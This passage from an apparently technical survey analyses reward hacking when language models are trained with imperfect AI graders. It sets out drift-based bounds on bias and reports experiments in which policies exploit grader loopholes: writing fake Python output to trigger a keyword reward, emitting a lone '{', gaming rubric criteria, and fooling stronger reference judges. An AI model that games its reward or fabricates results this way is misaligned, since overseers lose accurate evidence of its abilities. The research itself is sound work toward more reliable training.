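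### Privacy loss when intermediate steps stay hidden

Privacy loss can level off too. The composition theorems add up the losses of all steps as if the developer published every intermediate model, but developers often publish only the last one. Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, study the privacy of that final model. They assume that the losses are smooth and convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) and that the parameters stay within a region of diameter D. For a wide range of settings, the Rényi privacy loss of order α after T steps is then, up to a constant factor,

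(αL²/(n²σ²)) · min(T, Dn/(Lη))

Here n is the number of records, L is the largest possible gradient of one record, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and η is the step size. Earlier bounds had T in place of the minimum, so they kept growing as T increased. With 1,000 records, D = L = 1 and η = 0.1, the loss stops growing after roughly 10,000 steps.

To see why, suppose two runs use datasets that differ in one record. That record moves the two models apart by at most about Lη/n per step on average. The models can never be further apart than D, the diameter of the region, and they need about Dn/(Lη) steps to get that far. Altschuler and Talwar therefore assume the models are D apart about Dn/(Lη) steps before the end, and count privacy loss only from there. Over the remaining steps, the noise gradually hides the distance between the models, and convexity ensures that identical gradient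 updates cannot push them further apart.

On a non-convex loss, such as that of a neural network, two nearby models can be on opposite sides of a ridge, and descent then drives them apart. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) constructs a non-convex loss whose gradients write information about all earlier models into the next one. The final model then leaks as much as the full sequence of models, so hiding the intermediate steps gives no extra privacy in general. *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (Chien and Li, 2024) proves that the leakage is still limited for some non-convex losses, given a bounded region in which the gradient doesn't change too abruptly. For smooth losses, this bound levels off later and at a higher value than in the convex case.

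Plateaus in privacy loss and in bias can both result from contraction, the tendency of updates to shrink the effect of earlier ones. In the one-dimensional example with curvature 1, each update removes 1% of the error. If the developer corrected the grader after the error had settled at 0.1, another 500 updates would reduce it to below 0.001. With zero curvature, correcting the grader would stop the bias from adding more error, but further updates would not remove the error already there.

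As long as the grader's bias lasts, however, it affects every update. It can shift the whole gradient, not just one record's share of it, so training can plateau far from the unbiased optimum.

### The optimum of the biased reward

When the policy stops changing, ∇R̄ and ∇b̄ cancel, so the policy is at a stationary point of the average proxy reward, R̄ + b̄. If training succeeds in maximizing the proxy reward, this point is its optimum. The grader's scores stop rising there, just as they would after successful training with an accurate grader. In the keyword example, the average score could approach 1 while the true reward approached 0.

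The policy can lose only a limited amount of true reward, and how much it loses depends on how far it can move towards responses that the grader overrates. But its true reward may still peak partway through the run. If the policy first learns to give more correct answers and only later adopts the keyword, its true reward rises and then falls while the grader's scores keep climbing.

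## How the policy's drift, not the number of gradings, limits the damage

A grader's bias harms the policy only by making overrated responses more likely. The harm therefore depends on how far the policy has drifted from its reference, and a long run that stays close to the reference can do less damage than a short one that moves far from it. The limit a developer can put on the harm from a given drift depends on whether it knows the largest bias on any possible response or only the typical bias on the reference policy's responses.

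The grader's average score for a policy π is the sum of the policy's average true reward, J(π), and the grader's average bias on that policy, b̄(π).

### When the bias is small on every response

Suppose the bias lies between −ε and ε for every prompt and every possible response. Let π̂ be the policy with the highest average score from the grader, and π* the policy with the highest average true reward. Then

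J(π̂) ≥ J(π̂) + b̄(π̂) − ε

≥ J(π*) + b̄(π*) − ε

≥ J(π*) − 2ε

The first and last lines use the limit on the bias, and the middle line holds because no policy has a higher average score than π̂. The policy π̂ therefore loses at most 2ε of true reward. The number of updates does not appear in the proof. With ε = 0.05 the loss is at most 0.10, whereas the convergence theorem for GRPO gave a bias term of 1,600 in one example with the same bias. However, the proof assumes that training finds π̂. A policy whose average score is η below the highest can lose up to 2ε + η.

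The loss can come close to 2ε. For example, when ε is 0.05, a response worth 0.60 can get a score of 0.55 while one worth 0.51 gets 0.56. The policy then learns to give the second and loses 0.09. Shifts common to all responses to a prompt do no harm, so the range of the bias matters more than its size. If the bias on each prompt stays within an interval of width w, the loss is at most w. The loss from a grader that gives long answers a bonus of 0.05 is therefore at most 0.05.

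No one can certify such a limit for language. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, and one badly overrated response is enough to invalidate the guarantee. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator, where the true goal is short commutes and the proxy reward is average speed. The self-driving cars learned to block a highway on-ramp, so that traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars on the ramp waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so in ordinary traffic a higher average speed usually means shorter commutes. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that realistic proxies can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations. An AI grader with a fixed scale can be wrong by at most the length of the scale, but a guarantee with an ε that large rules out no possible error.

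### When the bias is small on average

A developer can estimate the typical bias on the reference policy's responses by having people score a sample of them. To extend this estimate to the trained policy π, let w(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) be the factor by which training has changed the probability of response y. Then

b̄(π) = Σ π(y) · b(y) = Σ π_ref(y) · w(y) · b(y)

The last sum is the average of w·b under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares:

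b̄(π) ≤ √(E_ref[w²]) · √(E_ref[b²])

The average of w under the reference is 1, because the probabilities under π sum to 1. So E_ref[w²] equals 1 plus the variance of w. This variance is the *χ² divergence* (chi-squared divergence) of π from the reference, and the bound becomes

b̄(π) ≤ √((1 + χ²) · E_ref[b²])

Tang, Chen and He (2026) prove this bound for reward models in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. They assume that the trained policy gives only responses that were possible in the reward model's training data, and that χ² is finite. A change in the prompts also counts as drift. If half of the training prompts were medical and half legal, and users send only medical ones, the ratio is 2 on medical prompts and 0 on legal ones, so the bound grows by a factor of √(0.5 × 4), or about 1.41.

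If a policy moves entirely onto a fraction p of the reference's responses and keeps their relative proportions, 1 + χ² equals 1/p. With a root-mean-square bias of 0.05, moving onto half of the responses allows an average bias of up to 0.07, and moving onto 1% of them allows up to 0.5. At 0.25% the bound reaches 1, so it no longer limits the bias of grades on a scale from 0 to 1.

The bound also has a version that ignores any bias common to all responses:

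b̄(π) − b̄(π_ref) ≤ √(χ² · Var_ref(b))

With this version, a developer can be sure that the true reward has risen if the grader's average score has risen by more than the right-hand side.

The Cauchy–Schwarz bound has the right order of magnitude, because no method can do much better with the same information. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that every method of choosing responses using only the reference policy and the grader's scores will, in the worst case, fall short of some comparison policy by at least ¼√(C · E_ref[b²]), where C is the value of 1 + χ² allowed for the comparison policy.

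### KL and Rényi versions

Training software usually tracks KL divergence instead of χ². Its unit is the *nat*, the unit of a natural logarithm. A limit on KL gives a useful limit on bias only if large errors are rare enough. For every positive λ,

λ · b̄(π) ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) + ln E_ref[e^(λb)]

Suppose the errors are light-tailed in the sense that the last term is at most λ · b̄(π_ref) + λ²σ²/2, as it would be for a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Dividing by λ and choosing the best value, λ = √(2KL)/σ, gives

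b̄(π) − b̄(π_ref) ≤ σ√(2KL)

*Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves this inequality for rewards, and it also holds for the bias. With σ = 0.05, the average bias can rise by at most about 0.02 for a drift of 0.1 nats and about 0.22 for a drift of 10 nats. For errors with somewhat heavier tails, the bound has an extra term proportional to KL.

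Hölder's inequality, which generalises Cauchy–Schwarz, gives a bound for every Rényi divergence of order α above 1:

b̄(π) ≤ e^((α−1)D_α/α) · (E_ref[|b|^q])^(1/q), where q = α/(α − 1)

D_α is the divergence of π from the reference, which privacy accountants also add up over training steps. Setting α = 2 gives the χ² bound. As α approaches 1, the first factor approaches 1 and the second approaches the largest bias on any response, so the bound no longer depends on drift. As α grows, the second factor approaches the average absolute bias, but the first approaches the largest ratio w. A developer who knows little about rare errors therefore needs to tightly limit how much more likely training can make any rare response.

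Mroueh also proves a bound for orders between 0 and 1. It assumes light tails under both policies, with parameters σ_π and σ_ref:

rise in average reward ≤ √(2((1 − α)σ_π² + ασ_ref²) · D_α/α)

This can be tighter than the KL bound when rewards vary less under the trained policy than under the reference.

These inequalities limit improvement as well as harm, because the true reward can't rise by more than its own σ√(2KL) either. Mroueh shows that the limit is lower if the grader's overestimates increase with drift. If they increase by at least δ per nat, the true reward rises by at most about σ√(2KL) − δKL. Strictly, the second KL is that of a policy trained on the true reward, so this form assumes that the two KLs are similar. With σ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the limit peaks at 0.4 after 8 nats and returns to zero at 32, beyond which the policy must be worse than the reference.

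### A loophole with a probability of one in 10,000

Suppose the grader is perfect except that it gives full marks to one kind of worthless response. Its bias is 1 on this loophole and 0 elsewhere. If the reference policy uses the loophole with probability 0.0001, the mean squared bias under that policy is also 0.0001. People who checked 500 of the reference policy's responses would have a 95% chance of seeing no error.

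A policy that moves wholly onto the loophole drifts by ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. Its 1 + χ² is 10,000, so the χ² bound is √(10,000 × 0.0001) = 1, which exactly equals its average bias. Much smaller drifts also do damage. For each amount of drift, the table shows the highest possible loophole probability, which is also the policy's average bias, and the two bounds on that bias.

| Drift from the reference (nats) | Highest loophole probability | χ² bound | KL bound |
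|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.4% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 1 | 15.5% | 15.6% | 33% |
| 9.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A drift of 0.1 nats over a response of 1,000 tokens averages only 0.0001 nats per token, yet it can make the loophole more than 200 times as likely. An average of 0.01 nats per token would add up to 10 nats, enough for the policy to always use the loophole.

The KL bound in the table uses σ = 0.23, the smallest value for which the light-tail condition holds. The ordinary standard deviation of the bias is only 0.01. A developer who used that figure instead would calculate a limit of 0.04 for a policy whose average bias is 1.

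Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, use a measure of error that can give rare errors more weight:

(1/t) · ln E_ref[e^(t·b²)]

It is close to the mean squared bias when t is near zero and to the largest squared bias when t is very large. For the loophole, it rises from 0.0001 near t = 0 to 0.075 at t = 9.2 and 0.54 at t = 20. But a developer who estimated it from a sample that didn't include the loophole would get zero at every t.

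Most training penalizes drift instead of setting a fixed limit on it. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. If all other responses score 0, the loophole reaches a probability of 1.5% at β = 0.2 and 69% at β = 0.1. Huang and colleagues study a penalty of β/2 times χ², under which the factor grows only in proportion to 1/β. At β = 0.1 the loophole becomes 11 times as likely and reaches 0.11%. The two penalties have different units, so equal values of β don't mean equal strictness, and the χ² penalty would also hold back a rare response that deserved its high score. But Huang and colleagues prove that a χ² penalty of the right strength achieves the best possible order of error, while in some cases no strength of KL penalty does.

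Drift can occur even without training. In *best-of-N* sampling, the reference policy writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. With N = 10,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one response uses the loophole, so most of the answers the system returns are worthless. Mroueh shows that the drift of best-of-N is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 8.2 nats here.

A developer who relies on a drift limit also has to measure drift accurately. Tang and colleagues study the common practice of estimating KL from sampled log-ratios and clipping extreme values to keep training stable. If the software clips log-ratios at 5, a policy that uses only the loophole appears to have drifted by 5 nats instead of 9.2, and more samples would not correct the error.

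### Why limits on single updates do not add up

GRPO's clipping rule restrains each update relative to the policy just before it. The policy's total drift from the reference can still be far larger than the sum of these small changes, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality.

A normal distribution with a fixed spread s shows why. Moving its mean by a distance d produces a KL divergence of d²/(2s²), so an update of 10⁻⁵ nats moves the mean by about 0.0045s. If 1,000 such updates go in perpendicular directions, their squared distances add up, and the total drift is 0.01 nats. If they all go in the same direction, the distances add up to about 4.5s, and the total drift is 10 nats. The KL divergences of the individual updates sum to 0.01 nats in both cases.

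Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxed Triangle Inequality for Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions*, derive the worst case for two successive changes to a normal distribution. If the changes are small, with divergences ε₁ and ε₂, the total can reach

ε₁ + ε₂ + 2√(ε₁ε₂) = (√ε₁ + √ε₂)²

So in the worst case, the square roots of the divergences add up. Over many updates, the total divergence can be even larger if the distribution widens. For example, 1,000 updates that each raise the variance by 0.63%, again at 10⁻⁵ nats per update, move the distribution about 270 nats from where it started.

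Similarly, about 350 updates of 10⁻⁵ nats each can raise the loophole's probability from 0.01% to 50%, and about 700 can raise it to nearly 100%. These 700 changes add up to 0.007 nats, while the policy's drift from the reference is 9.2 nats. Rényi accounting can add up privacy losses because each loss compares two runs with the same history, whereas the divergences here compare each policy with its predecessor.

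In practice, the updates seem closer to all pointing in one direction than to pointing in unrelated ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, tracked the weights of models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters through reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. In one main run, a straight line over time fitted more than 70% of the weights with an R² above 0.7. The log-probabilities of words changed in a similarly linear way, and "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely. The pattern held in all 13 training set-ups they tried. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) also reports smooth, nearly straight paths for the main component of the weight changes.

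An R² of 0.7 is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a random walk with no preferred direction fits a straight line with an average R² of about 0.44. But Wang and colleagues also explain the fit by proving that, while the weights stay close to their starting values, GRPO's gradient stays close to a fixed direction, which is the average gradient of the responses that succeeded at the start. Their rewards came from fixed checks. If an AI grader supplied the rewards instead, the successful responses would include those it wrongly accepted, so its bias could become part of that fixed direction.

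If the policy moves steadily in one direction, its KL divergence from the reference grows roughly with the square of the number of updates, at least early on. Doubling the length of the run then quadruples the divergence and doubles the limit σ√(2KL). A developer who wants to stop training at a set amount of drift needs to measure it from the original reference policy, because replacing the reference with the current policy partway through would leave out all the earlier drift.

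### Low average error and high regret

The loophole is an example of what Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call *error-regret mismatch*, in which a learned reward model has a low average error on its data but the policy that maximises its scores has high regret. Regret here is the shortfall in true reward, scaled so that the best possible policy has 0 and the worst has 1.

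Fluri and colleagues first prove a positive result. If every response has some chance of appearing in the data, then a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But to guarantee a regret below L, the error may have to be as low as

p_min · L/√2

or lower, as a fraction of the range of rewards. Here p_min is the probability of the rarest response. If p_min is 10⁻¹² and the developer accepts a regret of 0.1, the average error has to be below 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. Fluri and colleagues show that this requirement can't be relaxed by more than a factor of √2.

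For any fixed level of error, a mismatch is possible whenever some bad policy uses only responses that are rare in the data. A reward model can overrate those responses without raising its average error much. Lukas Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that answers dangerous questions with a cat emoji in place of every space. Hardly any training data would contain such answers, so the reward model could score them highly by mistake. Collecting different data may not help. If the allowed error is 1%, 100 non-overlapping bad styles of answering make every possible dataset unsafe, because at least one of the styles must make up 1% of the data or less.

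A KL penalty doesn't remove the problem. Fluri and colleagues prove that RLHF with such a penalty can still end in high regret if, for every prompt, the reference policy gives at least one bad response a low enough probability. Language models are likely to meet this condition because they spread a tiny share of their probability over an enormous number of responses.

These theorems describe the worst case. A dataset counts as unsafe if even one reward model with low error would lead to a bad policy, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Fluri acknowledges that deep learning often does better than its worst case, and that it is unclear how many of the failures seen in practice have this cause. The theorems show that low average error does not guarantee a good policy, but not that most graders with low error produce bad ones.

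### Guarantees from correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues base their guarantee on the correlation r between the proxy reward and the true reward, measured on the responses of a base policy, which plays the role of the reference. They define *reward hacking* as training on such a proxy that leaves the policy with less true reward than the base policy had. Let g be the rise in the average proxy reward and G the rise in the average true reward, each in units of its own standard deviation under the base policy. Then

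G ≥ (1/r) · (g − √((1 − r²)χ²))

A developer could estimate r once, from human scores of the base policy's responses, and then track g and χ² during training. By Cauchy–Schwarz, g cannot exceed √χ². With r = 0.9, the right-hand side is positive if g is more than 44% of that maximum. With r = 0.5, g has to be more than 87% of it.

The loophole shows that, with enough drift, true reward can fall even when the correlation is excellent. If half of the base policy's responses are right, the loophole lowers r only from 1 to 0.9998. When the policy moves wholly onto the loophole, the average score rises by one standard deviation, from about 0.5 to 1. But χ² is then about 10,000, which makes the subtracted term 2, so the bound allows true reward to fall by one standard deviation. True reward does fall by that much, from 0.5 to 0.

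Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst case over all true rewards with the given correlation:

G ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

If r = 0.9 and g is at its maximum of √χ², the new bound guarantees a rise of 0.9√χ², compared with 0.63√χ² from the earlier formula. Both bounds become positive at the same value of g, so the new one guarantees larger improvements but doesn't identify any additional policies as safe. The new bound also requires that the policy give only responses that the reference could have given. Liu and colleagues note that the correlation doesn't limit how bad the true reward can be for other responses.

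Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties on drift in five environments, including RLHF, where a large reward model supplied the "true" reward and a smaller one the proxy. The base policy had a true reward of 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16, while a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and a χ² penalty to 16.94. Using either penalty mattered far more than the choice between them, since their results differed by less than the variation among runs with the KL penalty. Both results are for the best penalty strength, which the researchers selected by true reward, and a developer who has only the grader's scores can't do that.

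How the policy's drift was measured mattered more when the policy acted over many steps. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A penalty on changes in the policy's individual decisions failed to improve on the base policy, because slightly smaller doses gradually led to very different blood sugar levels. A penalty on changes in the situations the policy reached and the actions it took there cut the loss in true reward by about a third compared with the base policy. The two penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single answer but can differ greatly for an agent that takes many actions.

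### Heavy-tailed errors

The KL bound fails if the errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy, without any gain in true reward.

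The policy does this by making extreme errors slightly more common. Suppose an error above t has probability t⁻³ under the reference. If the policy raises the probability of errors above 1,000 from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻³, they add at least 1 to its average score, and the policy drifts about 0.013 nats from the reference. Raising the probability of errors above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁶ gives the same increase with a drift of only 0.00003 nats. In the loophole example, where no error exceeded 1, the same increase required a drift of 9.2 nats.

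Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, weakening the KL penalty raises the true reward without limit, provided that the true reward is also light-tailed and has no upper limit. But they doubt that errors are independent in practice. For example, a grader that prefers long answers makes errors that depend on length, and length may also affect quality.

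Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails. The scores Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 responses from a chat model were approximately normal, as were those a smaller model gave to random text. The researchers also searched for inputs that Starling would overrate. Using the best one 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of drift and raised the average score by only about 0.02. The reward models therefore looked light-tailed, although the tests measured scores, not the errors in them.

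An AI grader with a fixed scale can't have heavy-tailed errors in the strict sense, because no error can exceed the length of the scale. But light tails don't rule out a loophole. A loophole with a probability of 10⁻⁴ per response would have a 20% chance of never appearing in 16,000 responses. If it did appear once or twice with an ordinary top score, the distribution of scores would look the same as it would without the loophole.

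## What training experiments show about error rates and outcomes

The worst-case theorems don't show how often a grader with few errors leads to a bad policy in practice. Researchers can test this by training a policy on one grader's scores while separately tracking the policy's true reward or its scores from a better grader. If error rates predicted outcomes well, the graders with the fewest errors before training would produce the best policies.

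### Errors planted in a perfect checker

Egashira and colleagues trained two models to solve sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check the answers exactly, so they could add chosen errors to its verdicts and still record the true reward. Each run lasted 500 steps, with 256 responses per step. The table shows the percentage of 500 new sums that each policy answered correctly after training.

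| Error planted in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response with "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
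| Accepts any response with "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, although when the checker rejected half of OLMo3-7B's right answers, the model was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps. The "python" keyword error destroyed both models' ability to solve the task, even though a keyword error can start with a very low false-positive rate. A checker that accepted half of all wrong answers throughout training did far less damage.

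The two keywords had such different effects because they came with different behaviour. With "Certainly", the policy began its answers with that word and then worked through the sum mostly correctly. It stopped improving because almost every response scored 1, which left no score differences within a group to learn from. With "python", it wrote something like a Python program and then made up the program's output. Training reinforced these made-up answers over ordinary working.

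Egashira and colleagues measure this difference by a trigger's *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that responses containing the trigger would get from a perfect checker. A positive value means these responses are right more often than others in their group. They trained 51 policies, each with a checker that accepted any response containing a particular three-word trigger phrase. The phrase "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of responses before training and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. The policy trained with that trigger ended with a true reward of 0.02. "To the result" was about as common but had a conditional advantage of +0.27, and its policy reached 0.68. "Let me verify" had a conditional advantage of −0.14 but appeared in only 5.9% of responses. Its policy learned to solve the sums without the phrase and reached 0.89, about the same as with a perfect checker.

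A checker with fewer errors can produce a worse policy. One experiment started with a checker that accepted wrong answers close to the right one, then halved the accepted range so that it covered only overestimates or only underestimates. The new checkers accepted fewer wrong answers, but the policies trained with them did worse, especially with OLMo3-7B. The one-sided error probably taught the policies to overestimate or underestimate. By contrast, a checker that rejected every correct answer in English started with a false-negative rate near 100% but only delayed learning, because the Qwen model switched to Chinese.

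How reliably the checker makes an error also matters. When it accepted wrong "python" responses 80% of the time, training no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the policy didn't exploit the error. This is probably because a made-up answer earns only 0.5 on average at that rate, which is less than the policy earns by working out the answer once it gets more than half of its sums right. Using the perfect checker once every ten steps meant that runs which had plateaued were only delayed, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it once every two steps.

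The same error can be harmless for a different policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so it learned about as well from the faulty checker as from a perfect one.

### Predicting which error a policy will exploit

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the grader's weakness and the policy's habits in a single number. The *exposure* of a pattern is the number of rewarded responses that it earns per step at the start of training:

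exposure = N · p · f

Exposure is N × p × f, where N is the number of responses per step, p is the share of responses that show the pattern, and f is the grader's false-positive rate on that pattern. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of them and that the grader wrongly accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1.

The researchers studied 14 patterns that some AI graders accept as the solution to a math problem, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, produced such responses only 19 times in 174,760 attempts, so they first fine-tuned it on examples that included each pattern at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4%. They rotated the rates among the patterns so that a pattern's frequency didn't depend on how readily the graders accepted it. They then did 36 training runs of 300 steps each with seven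 graders, including three control runs without planted patterns.

In 12 of these runs, the policy learned to exploit a pattern. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only six and the highest frequency in only two. Lyu and colleagues then planted two patterns in each of six other runs, chosen so that the one with higher exposure had either the lower false-positive rate or the lower frequency. In all six, the policy first exploited the pattern with higher exposure.

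A grader's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the policy would exploit it. One fine-tuned grader distinguished right answers from wrong ones with 97.9% accuracy, compared with 93.3% for the original model it was fine-tuned from. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned grader in all three runs but the original model in only one. The fine-tuned grader accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems and the original model on 13%, a difference that accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't measure.

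The grader had wrongly rewarded a pattern between 234 and 804 times before the policy began to exploit it. This count is a running total of the wrongly rewarded responses from each training step. Since the scores are 0 or 1, each of these responses adds one point of score movement, so the count also measures the total score movement caused by that pattern.

Doubling a pattern's exposure roughly halves the number of training steps before exploitation starts. The formula that Lyu and colleagues fitted to their main runs puts the start at about step 138 for an exposure of 2 and step 68 for an exposure of 4. In the six runs with two patterns, exploitation started 27–38% earlier than predicted but always within the 90% interval they had recorded beforehand.

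Unlike a privacy total, the count is not backed by a proof, and equal entries can have different effects. The policy exploited patterns only on problems it had rarely solved before training. On these problems, the vulnerable graders accepted about a fifth of all responses, so an accepted response that used a pattern received an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, they accepted nearly two thirds, and the advantage was 0.7 to 0.8. Some patterns had exposures of up to 9.4 on easy problems, but the policy never adopted them there.

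A developer also can't calculate the total exactly in advance, because training makes a rewarded pattern more common. In the main runs, the winning patterns were rewarded at 1.2 to 2.6 times their initial rate.

Exposure predicts only the first pattern to take hold. In six runs the policy later adopted a second pattern, and each time the grader accepted the second more often than the first. One of these later patterns had a starting exposure of 1.24, lower than that of any pattern that took hold first. Once the first pattern makes up most of a group's responses, the group's mean score approaches that pattern's acceptance rate, so only a kind of response that the grader accepts more often gets a positive advantage on average.

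Planting the patterns also limits what the experiments can show. At the policy's natural rate, all 14 patterns together would have had an exposure below 0.03, even with a grader that accepted every one. If exposure stayed constant, 234 rewards would take at least 7,800 steps, and the 300-step runs can't show whether the rule holds for that long. The experiments cover only one small policy, one kind of mathematics problem and patterns researchers already knew about.

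The time to exploitation also varied widely in Wang and colleagues' training environment, which adds a known bonus to an AI grader's score. They tried four features on two datasets. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight combinations, starting between step 68 and step 478, and never did in the other two. The size of the bias can't explain these differences, since it was the same in every run.

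Exploitation tended to begin earlier when the feature was more strongly associated with good responses during the first 60 steps. Wang and colleagues measured this association with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if successful responses show the feature more often than unsuccessful ones. For self-praise, the ratio was 0.53 on one dataset and 0.57 on the other, and exploitation began at steps 478 and 460. The other four combinations of feature and dataset had ratios between 0.86 and 1.09, and exploitation began between steps 68 and 301. There were only six runs, but a plausible explanation is that rewarding good responses also spreads the features that often accompany them.

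### Weak and strong graders in medicine and science

A planted error is easy to track, but it may be simpler than a real grader's errors. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with unmodified AI graders on open-ended medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a *rubric*, a weighted list of criteria for a good answer. The grader decided which criteria a response met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

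The researchers compared a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. As a reference, they used three leading models from different companies. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the grader credited now but not 25 steps earlier, and calculated the weighted share that all three reference models rejected. They call this share the *exploitation rate*.

| Grader and subject | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training |
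|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Weak, science | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong, medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong, science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The better grader here did have the lower error rate before training, but the initial error rate didn't predict how much worse the weak grader would become. The exploitation rate rose by 26 points in medicine and by 12 in science, where the initial error rate was nearly twice as high. When the policy had 14 or 32 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, the exploitation rate in medicine again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

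The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy isn't getting worse. When a policy stops making real progress, errors make up a larger share of its new credits, even if the number of errors stays the same. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with criteria written by physicians. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while its training reward kept rising. The policy trained with the strong grader kept its improvement. The self-internalization gap, a measure based on the policy's own probabilities, showed a similar difference.

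The strong grader's error rates are harder to interpret because some of its apparent errors may be errors by the three reference models. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared graders with human experts on other responses, the reference models' unanimous verdict scored 80.5 in medicine on macro-F1, a measure of agreement. The strong grader scored 80.2 and the weak one 76.3.

Even applying the rubric perfectly wouldn't guarantee good answers. After a policy was trained with the strong grader in medicine, three judge models using the rubric preferred it to the untrained policy on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, the same models preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%, and found the trained policy's answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only about 9%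 penalised errors or unwanted content. A grader's error rate is measured against the rubric, so it doesn't include this kind of bias.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, kept the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and changed how training used its verdicts. In their ordinary medical run with an 8-billion-parameter policy, the weak grader's score climbed to 72%, while the score from a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined. In science, the stronger grader's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

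The remedy leaves out a random 30–50% of each rubric's criteria at every step and scores all responses to a question on the rest. Leaving out half of the criteria raised the average score from the stronger grader over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Peak scores hardly changed in medicine and rose slightly in science, so most of the benefit came from a slower decline. Smaller policies usually benefited too, but by varying amounts, and leaving out 60% was slightly worse than leaving out nothing.

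This method leaves the grader's bias in place. Before the division by the standard deviation, the average advantage keeps its direction and only shrinks by a constant factor. But the method adds noise, which is greatest for responses whose advantage depends on a single criterion. Yang and colleagues suggest that this slows shortcuts aimed at one criterion more than it slows general improvement, though they present this as intuition and ran each condition only once. Whatever the reason, policies trained with the same grader, with the same errors, differed by up to seven points.

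Replacing the grader may make the problem harder to detect. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026) compared graders that reason before giving a score with graders that don't. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, policies exploited the non-reasoning graders at every size. Policies trained with reasoning graders earned high scores from a stronger reference judge by fooling it. Their outputs reached a win rate of 89.6% on the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. Any experiment that uses a stronger AI grader as its reference could underestimate the harm in this way.

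### Why studies of noisy rewards disagree

Plesner and colleagues concluded that an imperfect verifier is good enough, while Zhu and Kang (2026) titled their paper *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. In their survey, Gupta and Joshi conclude that most such contradictions disappear after accounting for the kind of error. The outcome depends most on whether the policy can learn to produce the responses that the grader wrongly accepts.

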